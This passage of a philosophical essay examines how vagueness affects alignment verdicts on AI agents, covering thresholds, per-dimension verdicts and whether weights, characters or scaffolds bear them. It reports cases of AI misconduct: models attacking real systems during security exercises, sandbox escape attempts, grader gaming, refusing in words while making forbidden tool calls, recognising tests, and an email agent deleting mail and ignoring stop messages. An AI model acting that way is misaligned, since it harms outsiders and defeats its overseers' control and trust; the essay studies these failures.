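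We can use the same method to find out when "it is aligned or misaligned" is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we may set the minimum for agency anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 and the minimum for fit anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. A system is aligned if it reaches both minimums, and misaligned if it reaches only the minimum for agency.

| System | Agency | Fit | "Aligned" | "Misaligned" | "Aligned or misaligned" |
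|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.9 | 0.7 | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | True |
| Heating planner | 0.4 | 0.9 | Neither true nor false | False | Neither true nor false |
| Ordinary thermostat | 0.1 | 0.9 | False | False | False |

The coding agent passes every acceptable minimum for agency, so some sharpenings make it aligned and the others make it misaligned. The planner passes some minimums and fails others, so some sharpenings make it neither. "Aligned or misaligned" is therefore true of a system exactly when it is clearly an agent, even if its fit is doubtful. "Aligned or not aligned" is true of everything, including things that are not agents.

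This result depends on using the same minimum fit to define both words. If "misaligned" meant a fit below 0.3 and "aligned" a fit above 0.7, a clear agent with a fit of 0.5 would be neither. Likewise, if there were another colour between pink and red, "pink or red" would not be true of a blob of that colour.

On this view, the inspector can still say that the planner is not misaligned. The inspector can also say that the planner is aligned if it can be aligned or misaligned at all, because this is true wherever we put the minimum for agency. A rule that covers every system that is either aligned or misaligned applies to the coding agent, even though the inspector can't say which it is. Burnett and Sutton quote a similar example from Dorothy Edgington. It may be unclear whether a library book belongs under philosophy of language or philosophy of logic, but if the library has a joint section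 for both, the book clearly belongs there.

The thermostat's entry is open to dispute. Some sentences are neither true nor false because they presuppose something that isn't the case. If "aligned" presupposes that a system has aims, and the thermostat has none, then it is neither true nor false that the thermostat is aligned. Fine distinguishes these truth-value gaps from the ones vagueness produces, which we can close by extending a word's meaning without changing it. We could decide that the planner counts as an agent and still mean the same thing by "agent", but if the thermostat clearly has no aims, no such decision could make it true or false that the thermostat is aligned.

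The main objection is that supervaluationists must accept that some single addition in the series makes the difference, because this is true on every sharpening. They reply that no particular addition can truly be said to make the difference. Critics find it hard to see how there can then be such an addition at all.

Fine has since proposed a different approach, in which vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases and not to any single one. Someone who judges each system in our series in turn must suspend judgement about at least one of them, but it need not be any particular one. If this is right, nobody could prove to the inspector that the heating planner is a borderline case in itself.

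### Degrees of truth

Many-valued logicians give vague sentences degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so they can explain the paradox as a build-up of small errors. Suppose "this system cannot be aligned or misaligned" is completely true of system 1 and completely false of system 10,000, and its degree of truth falls by the same amount, about 0.0001, at each step. On a common rule for "if", every claim of the form "if this system cannot, the next one cannot either" is then about 0.9999 true. We hardly notice the missing 0.0001, but over 9,999 steps these losses add up to 1.

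This suits an inspector who would sooner report a number than a word. The trouble comes when we combine sentences. The usual system treats "not" and "and" as the partial-application view does, and gives a claim with "or" the higher of its two values. If "the coding agent is aligned" is 0.5 true, then:

- "It is not aligned" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 true.
- "It is aligned and not aligned" is 0.5 true, because both parts are.
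- "It is aligned or not aligned" is also 0.5 true.

Most philosophers think a contradiction should be completely false. Experiments suggest that ordinary speakers are more tolerant, and Burnett and Sutton report that many participants in one study accepted that a man of middling height was both tall and not tall. Giving a contradiction a value of 0.5 fits neither opinion. It also makes "the agent is aligned and not aligned" exactly as true as "the agent is aligned".

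Edgington found a further problem, which matters for comparing versions of a system. Suppose "aligned" is 0.4 true of the old version of an agent and 0.5 true of the new one. If the new version is more aligned, it can't be right that the old one is aligned and the new one isn't. But "the old one is aligned" is 0.4 true and "the new one isn't" is 0.5 true, and the rule for "and" gives the combined claim the lower value, 0.4. Defenders of the partial-application view therefore face both problems.

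Edgington's solution was to combine the values as we combine probabilities. On this method, a contradiction gets 0, and so does the claim about the two versions. But when we join independent borderline claims, the joint claim gets a lower value than any of them. If an agent is a borderline case of "honest", "obedient" and "careful", with an independent value of 0.5 for each, the claim that it is all three gets only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. With ten such qualities, the value would be about 0.001, although the agent isn't a clear failure in any respect.

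The numbers also need a justification, since it is hard to say what would make 0.62 rather than 0.61 the right value for a system. A single scale of truth also ranks all statements, which seems wrong for words with several dimensions. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, neither may be redder than the other. Similarly, two systems could differ in ways that leave neither more aligned than the other.

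### Standards that move with the setting

Contextualists think the standard for a vague word changes with the situation. The coding agent might be aligned enough for a chat product, where opening an irrelevant file does little harm, but not for controlling a power grid. So two inspectors who reach different verdicts about it in these two settings don't contradict each other.

The setting seems to affect the standard for fit more than the standard for agency. The heating planner's mistakes would be much more serious in a power station, but it is hard to see how moving it there could give it aims.

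Many contextualists also think that standards change as we judge a series of cases. Delia Graff Fara argued that what counts as "tall" depends on which differences matter to us, and that when we compare two nearly equal heights, it isn't worth distinguishing them. The boundary therefore never falls between the two cases we are comparing, and each step of the paradox seems true while we consider it.

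Diana Raffman predicted a related effect. Someone who goes along a row of colours from blue to green and then turns back will still call some patches "green" that they had earlier called "blue". An experiment by Raffman and two psychologists confirmed this. Similarly, an inspector going through our 10,000 systems might first find aims at system 6,000 but, on the way back, still find them at system 5,500. It would therefore be sensible to have several inspectors judge the systems in different orders.

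Contextualism supports the useful practice of stating the setting in the verdict. It is less successful as a complete theory of vagueness, because fixing the setting doesn't remove the borderline cases. Burnett and Sutton point out that even "tall for a highchair for two- to three-year-olds" has a blurred boundary. "Aligned enough to control this power grid" probably does too.

### Borderline cases of being borderline

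Adding a third verdict, "borderline", would not remove the inspector's difficulty, because it replaces one vague boundary with two. A fourth or fifth verdict would add more. Twilight separates day from night, but we are no more certain when twilight begins than when night does. Similarly, some systems will be borderline cases of "borderline aligned". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

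Higher-order vagueness, or vagueness about which cases are borderline, affects the theories differently. In our supervaluationist table, the minimum for agency could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, but we had no good reason to allow 0.3 and exclude 0.29. Many-valued logicians have to say exactly where the truth of "aligned" first falls below 1. Epistemicists have less difficulty because they already accept that vague terms have sharp boundaries we can't locate. They can add that the inspector may know that a system is aligned without knowing that they know it.

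Some philosophers think the problem is an illusion, partly because hardly anyone talks about borderline borderline cases. Others reply that people avoid such talk because it is confusing, not because it is meaningless.

Either way, vagueness need not make verdicts about agency useless. Dung accepts that there are probably borderline cases of agency, and asks only that a good account doesn't make most things borderline. Borderline cases around the middle of our series don't change how we classify the ordinary thermostat or the capable agent.

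Burnett and Sutton distinguish a more practical version of the problem from the others. Even if truth decreases gradually along the series, the inspector must either sign the certificate or not. If signing is justified only at a truth value of 0.8 or higher, a tiny difference between two systems will again determine whether signing is justified. If justification also comes in degrees, the inspector still has to draw a line by deciding how much is enough.

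### Drawing a line without discovering one

People who make rules can draw a precise line where a word's meaning doesn't supply one. A legislature can treat everyone under 18 as a child for the purposes of a law, although it hasn't discovered that childhood ends on a particular birthday. We judge such a line by whether it is simple, useful, and puts the clear cases on the right sides, rather than by whether it is true.

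A fixed line can keep irrelevant things, such as the order in which judges hear cases, from swaying their decisions in borderline cases. It can also prevent a practical version of the paradox. Edgington describes a dieter who doesn't care about the difference that one chocolate will make. Developers might similarly give an agent one more permission each week, and if they reviewed the agent only after a change that seemed important, they might never review it.

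*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) draws such a line. It calls a saved version of a model "dangerous" if more than 6 percent of its scoreable answers are misaligned. An answer is scoreable if it scores at least 50 for coherence and is neither a refusal nor unrelated computer code, and it is misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment. With 72 scoreable answers, going from four misaligned answers (5.6 percent) to five (6.9 percent) would move a model across the line.

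The 6 percent threshold lies between about 1.4 percent, which chance alone could produce in an ordinary model, and about 8 percent, where bad behaviour becomes noticeable. The researchers tried various thresholds on a separate set of data. A threshold of 5 percent did very slightly better on their main measure, but they chose 6 percent because it led to substantially fewer misses. This is a sensible way to set a threshold for an alarm, but it doesn't show that danger begins at 6 percent.

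The difference between 5 and 6 percent can matter. *Position* (2026) applied the same kind of test to models trained on harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned, or 5.88 percent. That model would be "dangerous" under a 5 percent line but not under a 6 percent one. (The two studies used different judge models, so the comparison is only rough.)

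Precise numbers can also hide vague judgements. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces judge instructions in which a coherence score of 50 means that an answer "kind of makes sense" but seems a bit confused. Evaluators treat this score differently. An answer with exactly 50 is scoreable in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, but not coherent enough to count as misaligned in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*. Neither treatment is a mistake about what coherence is, since each follows a rule the evaluators adopted.

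A rule-maker can also move a threshold that no longer serves its purpose. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computing power used in training to help decide which models pose a "systemic" risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. The European Commission can change it without a new law, but at the time of the report had not committed to doing so. If the Commission raised the threshold, some models would stop counting as systemic risks even though the models themselves had not changed.

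## Verdicts for separate dimensions of agency

If we set a threshold for agency, each system above it gets a single alignment verdict. Since agency has several dimensions, we could instead give a separate verdict for each dimension. For example, we could call a system aligned in its goals but misaligned in its planning.

Suppose a school asks an AI agent to raise money for a new roof. The agent adopts that goal and plans to achieve it by selling the pupils' home addresses. "Right goal, wrong plan" seems to describe the agent well. But it's hard to see what it would mean to add that the agent is aligned in its efficacy, its ability to affect the world without help.

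### Goals, plans and reasons

Three of Dung's five dimensions have content that can fit or clash with a principal's aims. Goal-directedness involves particular goals, planning involves particular steps, and intentionality involves particular reasons for acting. Strictly speaking, a verdict on alignment is about this content and not the level of the dimension, since a nurse and a fanatic may be equally goal-directed with different goals.

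One objection is that a bad plan is really a bad goal, which is right if the agent knew what it was doing. The school wants to protect its pupils as well as mend its roof, so an agent that shared all its aims and understood the plan would have rejected it. But an agent that believed the addresses were already public could share all those aims and still choose this unacceptable plan. That agent needs correct information, while one that understood the plan needs different priorities. "Misaligned in its planning" is a useful verdict when we don't yet know which kind of agent we have.

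In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that illustrate both possibilities. Its Claude models had got into other organisations' real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, so the fault lay in how they pursued the exercise's goals.

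Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Opus 4.7 was rather like the agent that thinks the addresses are public. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that it was not in one hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

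The behaviour of Mythos 5 also matters for intentionality, because the belief in a simulation seems to have guided the model less than its written reasoning suggested. Similarly, if someone says they drive to work because of the rain but drives just as often on dry days, rain is probably not the main reason. Anthropic calls Mythos 5's reasoning here biased, meaning that the model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

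We can judge a system's reasons only if it acts for reasons. If a language model doesn't do so in Dung's sense, its entry for intentionality should be left blank rather than marked as a pass. Dung is unsure how this dimension affects danger. A system that can revise its goals might be harder to predict, or it might be less inclined to seek power.

### Autonomy and efficacy as amplifiers

Autonomy and efficacy have no content of this kind. The ability to start work without a prompt or to send an email isn't directed at anything. Autonomy and efficacy mostly determine how far the consequences of goals and plans reach. The school agent's plan to sell the addresses is equally bad whatever the agent is able to do, but if it can only write suggestions, the headteacher can read the plan and delete it. If the agent controls the school's records and email, it may sell the addresses before anyone has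 read the plan.

The other three dimensions can also amplify consequences. For example, a system that plans further ahead can do more good or harm with the same goal.

| Dimension | What can fit or clash | What a higher level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | The goals | How persistently the system pursues them |
| Planning | The steps and subgoals | How distant a result it can reach |
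| Intentionality | The reasons it acts on | Whether it can question its goals, with unclear effects on danger |
| Autonomy | Nothing by itself | How much it does without anyone starting or guiding it |
| Efficacy | Nothing by itself | How much it changes without anyone's help |

The hardest case for this division is a system that takes more independence than its principal gave it. An agent that is allowed to draft a contract but also signs it seems to have gone wrong precisely in its autonomy. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that harm from agents generally lies in the relation between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted. Signing the same contract could be exactly what one user wanted and a serious breach for another.

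However, autonomy in Dung's sense is an ability, and the ability to sign without help is harmless until the agent uses it. The agent's mistake was to include signing in its plan, so we can classify the fault as one of planning, or of goals if the agent wanted more power than it had.

This answer works less well if autonomy means a habit of proceeding without asking, as in Boddy and Joseph's "independent operation". Principals can want more or less of this habit, so a system can ask them questions too often or too rarely. When Anthropic trained the released version of Mythos 5, it penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, presumably because an agent that keeps asking is a nuisance. I would also count this habit as part of planning, since whether to ask is a decision about the next step.

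Li and Zhao draw the stronger conclusion that training cannot make actions safe, because the text a model sees doesn't show what authority its user granted. They want software outside the model to give it only the permissions its task needs. This is sensible protection, but their argument understates what training can do. Opus 4.7 became more cautious when the text contained clues about authorisation, and a model that ignored such clues would be worse.

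Efficacy raises another difficulty, because giving a system tools can change what it plans to do as well as what it can accomplish. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test with financial transactions in which models that complied fully with the rules when they could only write text sometimes turned to high-risk behaviour once they had tools. The paper calls tools a "causal risk amplifier", but the phrase suggests that tools only magnify existing behaviour, and in this test the behaviour itself changed. We can still say that a verdict concerns the plan and not the tools, but we can't assume that a system tested without tools would make the same plans with them.

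### Verdicts about settings

The verdict "misaligned in its planning" applies to a system wherever it acts. Most evaluations support narrower verdicts about a setting, such as chat or a web browser, or about one type of task. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 and took fewer risks on its own initiative, but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

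A result from one setting rarely shows which dimension of agency is at fault. A model that breaks out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely, may be pursuing a high test score regardless of the consequences. Or it may have misjudged its permissions, or believe that nothing outside the sandbox is real. Researchers have to vary the setting to find out, as Anthropic did when it edited the evidence shown to its models.

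It is also risky to infer a system's behaviour in one setting from its behaviour in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young separate two assumptions behind such inferences. One is that a model's answers show how it would act inside a scaffold, and the other is that its behaviour in some situations carries over to the rest. A chatbot could give the same answer to every version of a question and still act differently once it had tools.

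### From chat to action

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, provided early evidence against the first assumption. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report, the researchers gave a misaligned model standard training on human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers. The model then behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks, which require it to act. Such training usually compares short text answers, so it may teach a model little about using tools.

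In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more directly on five open models. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, some harmful and some harmless. Each request came in three versions: ordinary chat, one with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. The tools could, for example, change a student's grade or retrieve a patient's record. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as placing an order without the required approval.

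The researchers then took the harmful requests that each model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call when the model had tools and there was no added pressure.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
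| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama look almost identical in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to the setting with tools more than twice as often as Llama's. The requests in that setting also named the tools to use, so part of the difference may come from the wording rather than the setting.

Command R's good result is misleading because the model used a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same pattern in larger models, which were tested with manipulative requests in six professional fields. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other five models. But Claude used no tools in 74 percent of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden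 calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. Much of Claude's advantage came from acting less often, so its higher score is weak evidence about the quality of its plans when it did act.

Cartagena and Teixeira also found 219 cases in which a model refused in words while making the forbidden tool call, even though its instructions stressed safety. Almost half of these were in legal tasks, where models readily wrote a refusal when confidentiality came up. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain such failures, since *SafePro* (2026) reports that models recognised unsafe instructions much better when asked to judge them than when asked to carry them out.

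These studies mostly test what Anthropic calls harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request. The model's action fits the user's aims but conflicts with those of the developer or the hospital whose records it opens. A verdict based on such a test therefore has to name the principal. The test also doesn't show that the model has harmful goals of its own.

The gap between chat and action also varies. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls 73 percent of the time when its instructions stressed safety and 16 percent when they encouraged tool use. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents are least safe at the start of a conversation, and that giving them a few ordinary tasks first largely removes this difference. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, handled harmful requests in agentic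 settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The important difference between settings may be whether misconduct would be rewarded, rather than whether the system has tools. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on 80 sets of tasks in which it could get a high score by cheating. The resulting model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations when this would satisfy a grader. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misconduct that would earn a high score.

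Judged setting by setting, this model would count as aligned in some settings and misaligned in others. The verdict that its goal is to satisfy the grader explains the whole pattern. It also predicts trouble in any new setting with a grader, even an untested one. This is the best reason to look for verdicts about separate dimensions of agency, although the evidence will nearly always come from behavior in particular settings.

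### Three ways to combine verdicts

Someone with several verdicts may still want to combine them. They could require a system to pass on every count, judge it by its worst result, or take a weighted sum of the results. These rules can give different overall verdicts, whether the separate results concern dimensions or settings.

After the incidents, Anthropic tested its models in two simulated settings. It measured how often a model took at least one severely harmful action in a security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. It also measured how often a model tried to cross the boundary of its sandbox in coding tasks that it could not finish without testing or crossing that boundary.

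| Model | Security exercise | Sandbox tasks | Worst result | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 26% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 31% | 23% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 33% | 16.5% |

Suppose a model passes a setting if it misbehaves in no more than 20 percent of runs. Each model fails one setting, so none is acceptable if a model must pass every setting. Sonnet 5 is best if we compare the models by their worst results, and Mythos 5.1 is best if we compare them by their averages.

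The weights matter too. If the security exercise has weight w and the sandbox tasks have weight 1 − w, Sonnet 5 scores 26 − 14w and Mythos 5.1 scores 33w. They tie when w is about 0.55, and Sonnet 5 is better for any larger weight. Opus 5 never comes first, whatever the weights. (Anthropic has reservations about using these tests to put its models in an exact order, so the example shows how the rules work better than it shows which model is best.)

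Requiring a pass on every count suits a decision about whether to allow a system at all, and it matches the ordinary use of "aligned", in which one serious failure makes a system misaligned. But it can't rank systems that all fail. Scoring each system by its worst result can rank them, but improvements elsewhere don't change its score. A weighted sum is reasonable for estimating total harm if the weights reflect how often a system will meet each setting and how bad a failure there would be. But it also lets good behaviour in one setting offset a disaster in another.

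Like a weighted total of agency, a weighted sum of verdicts on separate dimensions can count one fault several times, because a wrong goal usually leads to wrong plans and wrong reasons. Requiring a pass on every dimension avoids this repeated counting.

Autonomy and efficacy should affect how strict the other tests are rather than count toward the sum, since no amount of either is a pass or a failure. To pass, an agent that can send payments would have to overstep its instructions far less often than one that only drafts emails.

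### A specimen verdict

One example is a possible verdict for Claude Mythos 5.1, based on evidence from Anthropic's assessment of September 2026. The principal in this example is an organisation that wants its tasks done without harm to outsiders.

| Part | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Provisionally aligned | It never attacked a simulated Hugging Face to get an answer, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the task in the incidents with other Claude models. |
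| Planning in coding tasks | Aligned in the setting tested | It tried to leave its sandbox in 0 percent of runs. |
| Planning in security exercises | Misaligned | It took a severely harmful action in 33 percent of runs, always after stating that its surroundings were simulated. |
| Reasons | Uncertain | Its average score for biased reasoning was about 1.6, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, but a model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence. |
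| Autonomy and efficacy | No verdict | They depend on the deployment and determine how strict the other tests should be. |

The entry on security exercises is the easiest to dispute. The AI system that ran the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the model was right that its surroundings were simulated, so breaking into a computer there would harm nobody. Anthropic still considers the behaviour worrying because models may be unable to tell a simulation from the real thing, and the earlier incidents are a good reason to agree.

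*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the public version, Fable 5.1, as the same model with added filters. If we separate content from amplifiers, the entries on goals and planning should apply to both versions, while the filters limit what Fable 5.1 can do.

### Whether principals need a single answer

A hospital manager must either switch an agent on or leave it off. A natural objection to a table of five separate verdicts is that it leaves the hardest part of that decision to the manager, and that experts should simply say whether the system is aligned.

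Developers do give single overall verdicts. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It also reports that Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems, did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the company had assessed another model, Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". This is also a single verdict, but it is about danger, which depends on a system's abilities as well as its aims.

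A single verdict can hide the fact a principal most needs. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In the later security exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39 percent. A table of separate verdicts, with a blank entry for such exercises, would at least have shown readers that the comparison didn't cover them. It would not have revealed the difference between the models, because nobody had yet tested a case like this.

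The manager has to decide yes or no, but the verdict behind that decision can be more detailed. For example, a surveyor may report that a house has a sound roof and dangerous wiring. A builder who plans to rewire it anyway might buy it, while a family that wants to move in tomorrow should not. If the surveyor reported only "a fairly good house", neither would know enough to make a sensible choice.

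Detailed verdicts let a developer draw attention to the flattering entries, and most chatbot users will never read the rest. Evaluators could therefore publish the separate entries with a single yes or no for a stated use, and explain the rule that produced it. For Mythos 5.1, some evidence supports a yes for coding inside a sandbox, but the answer should be no for security exercises run without supervision on a computer connected to the internet.

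## Which part of a language model agent the verdict is about

Suppose an AI agent deletes emails that its owner wanted to keep, and we call it misaligned. We could mean the language model, the software around it, or the whole service, including the people who should be supervising the agent. These differ in how much agency they have, and a fault in one isn't necessarily a fault in the others.

### Five candidates

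There are at least five possible bearers of the verdict:

- The trained weights stay the same in every conversation and supply most of the agent's ability to reason and plan.
- The character is the personality that comes across in the model's text, usually that of a helpful assistant. It supplies fairly stable values and habits.
- A running conversation is the model at work on one exchange or task. It supplies what the agent currently has to go on, such as the contents of an inbox and a half-finished plan.
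- The model with its scaffold can also act. In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", which is another word for a scaffold.
- The deployed service adds permissions, company policies and human overseers. It supplies limits on what the agent can do, and someone who may notice a mistake.

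The weights supply dispositions as well as raw ability. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked two models factual questions along with false suggestions, such as that the capital of France is New York. They measured how strongly each answer showed up in a model's internal activity while it reasoned. When they strengthened one answer in that activity, the model's final reply followed it in 67 to 85 percent of cases. These belief-like states form during a particular reply, so an agent's beliefs about an inbox belong to the conversation, while the weights contain the dispositions to form them.

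Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that claims about a deployed system need evidence about the whole system. They imagine two medical services that use the same model. One passes a question about drug interactions straight to the model and returns its answer. The other makes the model first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. Because both services use the same weights, no test of the weights alone could distinguish them. This is a good argument about services, and it allows separate verdicts on models, which they also consider worth testing.

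### Characters and conversations

The AI researcher Shanahan describes a language model as playing roles, often a range of possible characters at once rather than a single fixed one. If this is right, a threatening reply is evidence of what a character wants, and the model doesn't want it, just as an actor playing Othello doesn't want to murder Desdemona. A verdict about aims would then apply to the character, and the most we could say against the weights is that they produce bad characters too readily.

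Some characters are more stable than this comparison suggests. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out that developers train models to play one helpful assistant by default. Beckmann and Butlin also trace emergent misalignment to a second recurring character, an "evil" one. One model, trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, later said it would invite Hitler to dinner. Researchers can strengthen or weaken such a character by changing the model's internal activity along a single direction. A verdict on such a character could carry over from one conversation to the next, but a developer who wanted to remove the character would still have to change the model's weights or interfere with its internal activity.

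Keeling and Street (2026) think characters arise between the user and the model as each tries to predict the other. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, they compare this to two friends playing a queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons. We can explain that game more simply by talking about the two players, so the queen and the bard don't have minds of their own. Keeling and Street argue that no such alternative explains a chatbot's character equally well, so the character plausibly passes Dennett's test for having beliefs and desires. Their account suits chat better than email management, where an agent may work for hours without communicating with its owner.

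In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, he rejects the abstract model partly because it never changes during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

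A service may also switch to a different model partway through a conversation. Chalmers thinks we would still be talking to the same thing, because the new model inherits the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model receives only the text. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", and its internal activity already represented "rabbit" before it began the line. If another model had taken over after the first two words, it would have received those words without the plan and might have chosen another rhyme.

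For an email agent, this determines whether a verdict reached on Monday is still about the same entity after an automatic switch to another model on Tuesday. Chalmers's answer suits the owner, who experiences one assistant. But a developer who has tested only the first model shouldn't assume the verdict holds for the second.

### Beliefs and desires in the scaffold

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini locate an agent's beliefs and desires in its architecture. The agents they discuss keep files of goals, plans and observations in ordinary language, and the scaffold determines how the model uses each file. In the simulated town that Park and colleagues built, a character called Sam Moore wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day looking for votes. The goal and the plan are Sam's, and the language model is more like his cerebral cortex. We don't have to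 understand its inner workings to know what Sam wants.

On this view, the verdict is about the model together with its scaffold, and we can find out the agent's aims by reading its files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this makes such agents much easier to align, because people can write down goals and limits in plain English. They consider the objection that a very advanced model might have goals of its own, and might write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly served them. They reply that the model isn't told that its output drives an agent, and that it could pursue a long-term scheme only by storing it in a memory that people can read.

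The first half of the reply no longer fits many agents. In the July 2026 incident, an agent wrote that its exploit was outside the intended scope, so the model had at least some information about its situation. The second half is stronger, but it protects us only if somebody reads the memory and the scheme takes long enough that the agent needs its memory to carry it out. The files may also misstate what guides the agent. A file might contain the goal "tidy the inbox" while the model's training inclines it to finish as fast as possible.

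### The email agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the scaffold OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Her instruction, which Willison reproduces, ended "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent went ahead without approval and ignored messages telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

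Yue's explanation was compaction. When a conversation gets too long for a model to take in, the scaffold replaces the earlier part with a summary, and this summary had left out the instruction. That is plausible, but other faults could produce the same deletions. Each would move the verdict somewhere else:

| Where the fault lies | What would show it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent obeys until compaction, and obeys again when someone restores the rule | The scaffold is misaligned |
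| Instructions | The deletions stop when someone removes a conflicting line | The agent is misaligned as configured |
| Weights | The model deletes emails with the rule in view, in several scaffolds | The model is misaligned |
| Permissions | The agent still tries to delete emails without approval, but can't once someone removes the tool | The service is unsafe, and the agent's aims need a separate verdict |

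*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence for the first row. The researchers ran an agent 100 times with a similar task and rule. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. When the researchers repeated the rule straight after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. So memory loss accounts for much of the fault but perhaps not all of it. In those 13 sessions, the model may have given too little weight to a rule it could see, or the summary may have misled it by describing the task as deleting emails.

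The instructions may also have been at fault. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had already removed every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. If so, the agent had one instruction to take the initiative and another to wait. A human assistant given both instructions by the same boss might also get it wrong, and we would correct the instructions first.

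The ignored messages are harder to blame on memory, because Yue sent them while the deletions were going on. If the model received "Stop don't do anything" and continued, that is evidence that the weights are at fault. But if the scaffold held the messages back until the model had finished, the model did not disobey them. We would need the scaffold's logs to know which happened.

Training can also make an agent less dependent on its memory. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on rules that they all obeyed while the rules were in context. After compaction, the models broke arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, in 50 percent of trials. For norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing secrets, violations rose by only 6 percentage points. A model trained to ask before deleting anything might have left Yue's inbox intact even after the summary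 lost her instruction. We could therefore fault the weights for lacking the habit of asking first, even if they contained no bad habits.

Permissions, like efficacy in general, mainly affect how much damage a mistake can do. If the agent could only move emails to a folder for review, the same mistake would have taken Yue a few minutes to fix. That restriction would improve the service without changing the agent.

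### The same model in different scaffolds

To find out how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its weights, researchers can keep the model fixed and change the rest. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, did this in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase European Union law. Four models each handled 156 cases in five scaffolds. An agent handled a case correctly if it broke no rule and also did everything it was required to do, such as making a refund that the customer was owed. The results for two of the models were:

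| Scaffold | Qwen3.8-flash-next | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's software looks everything up first | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| The model looks things up itself, with the rules in view | 89.7% | 88.5% |
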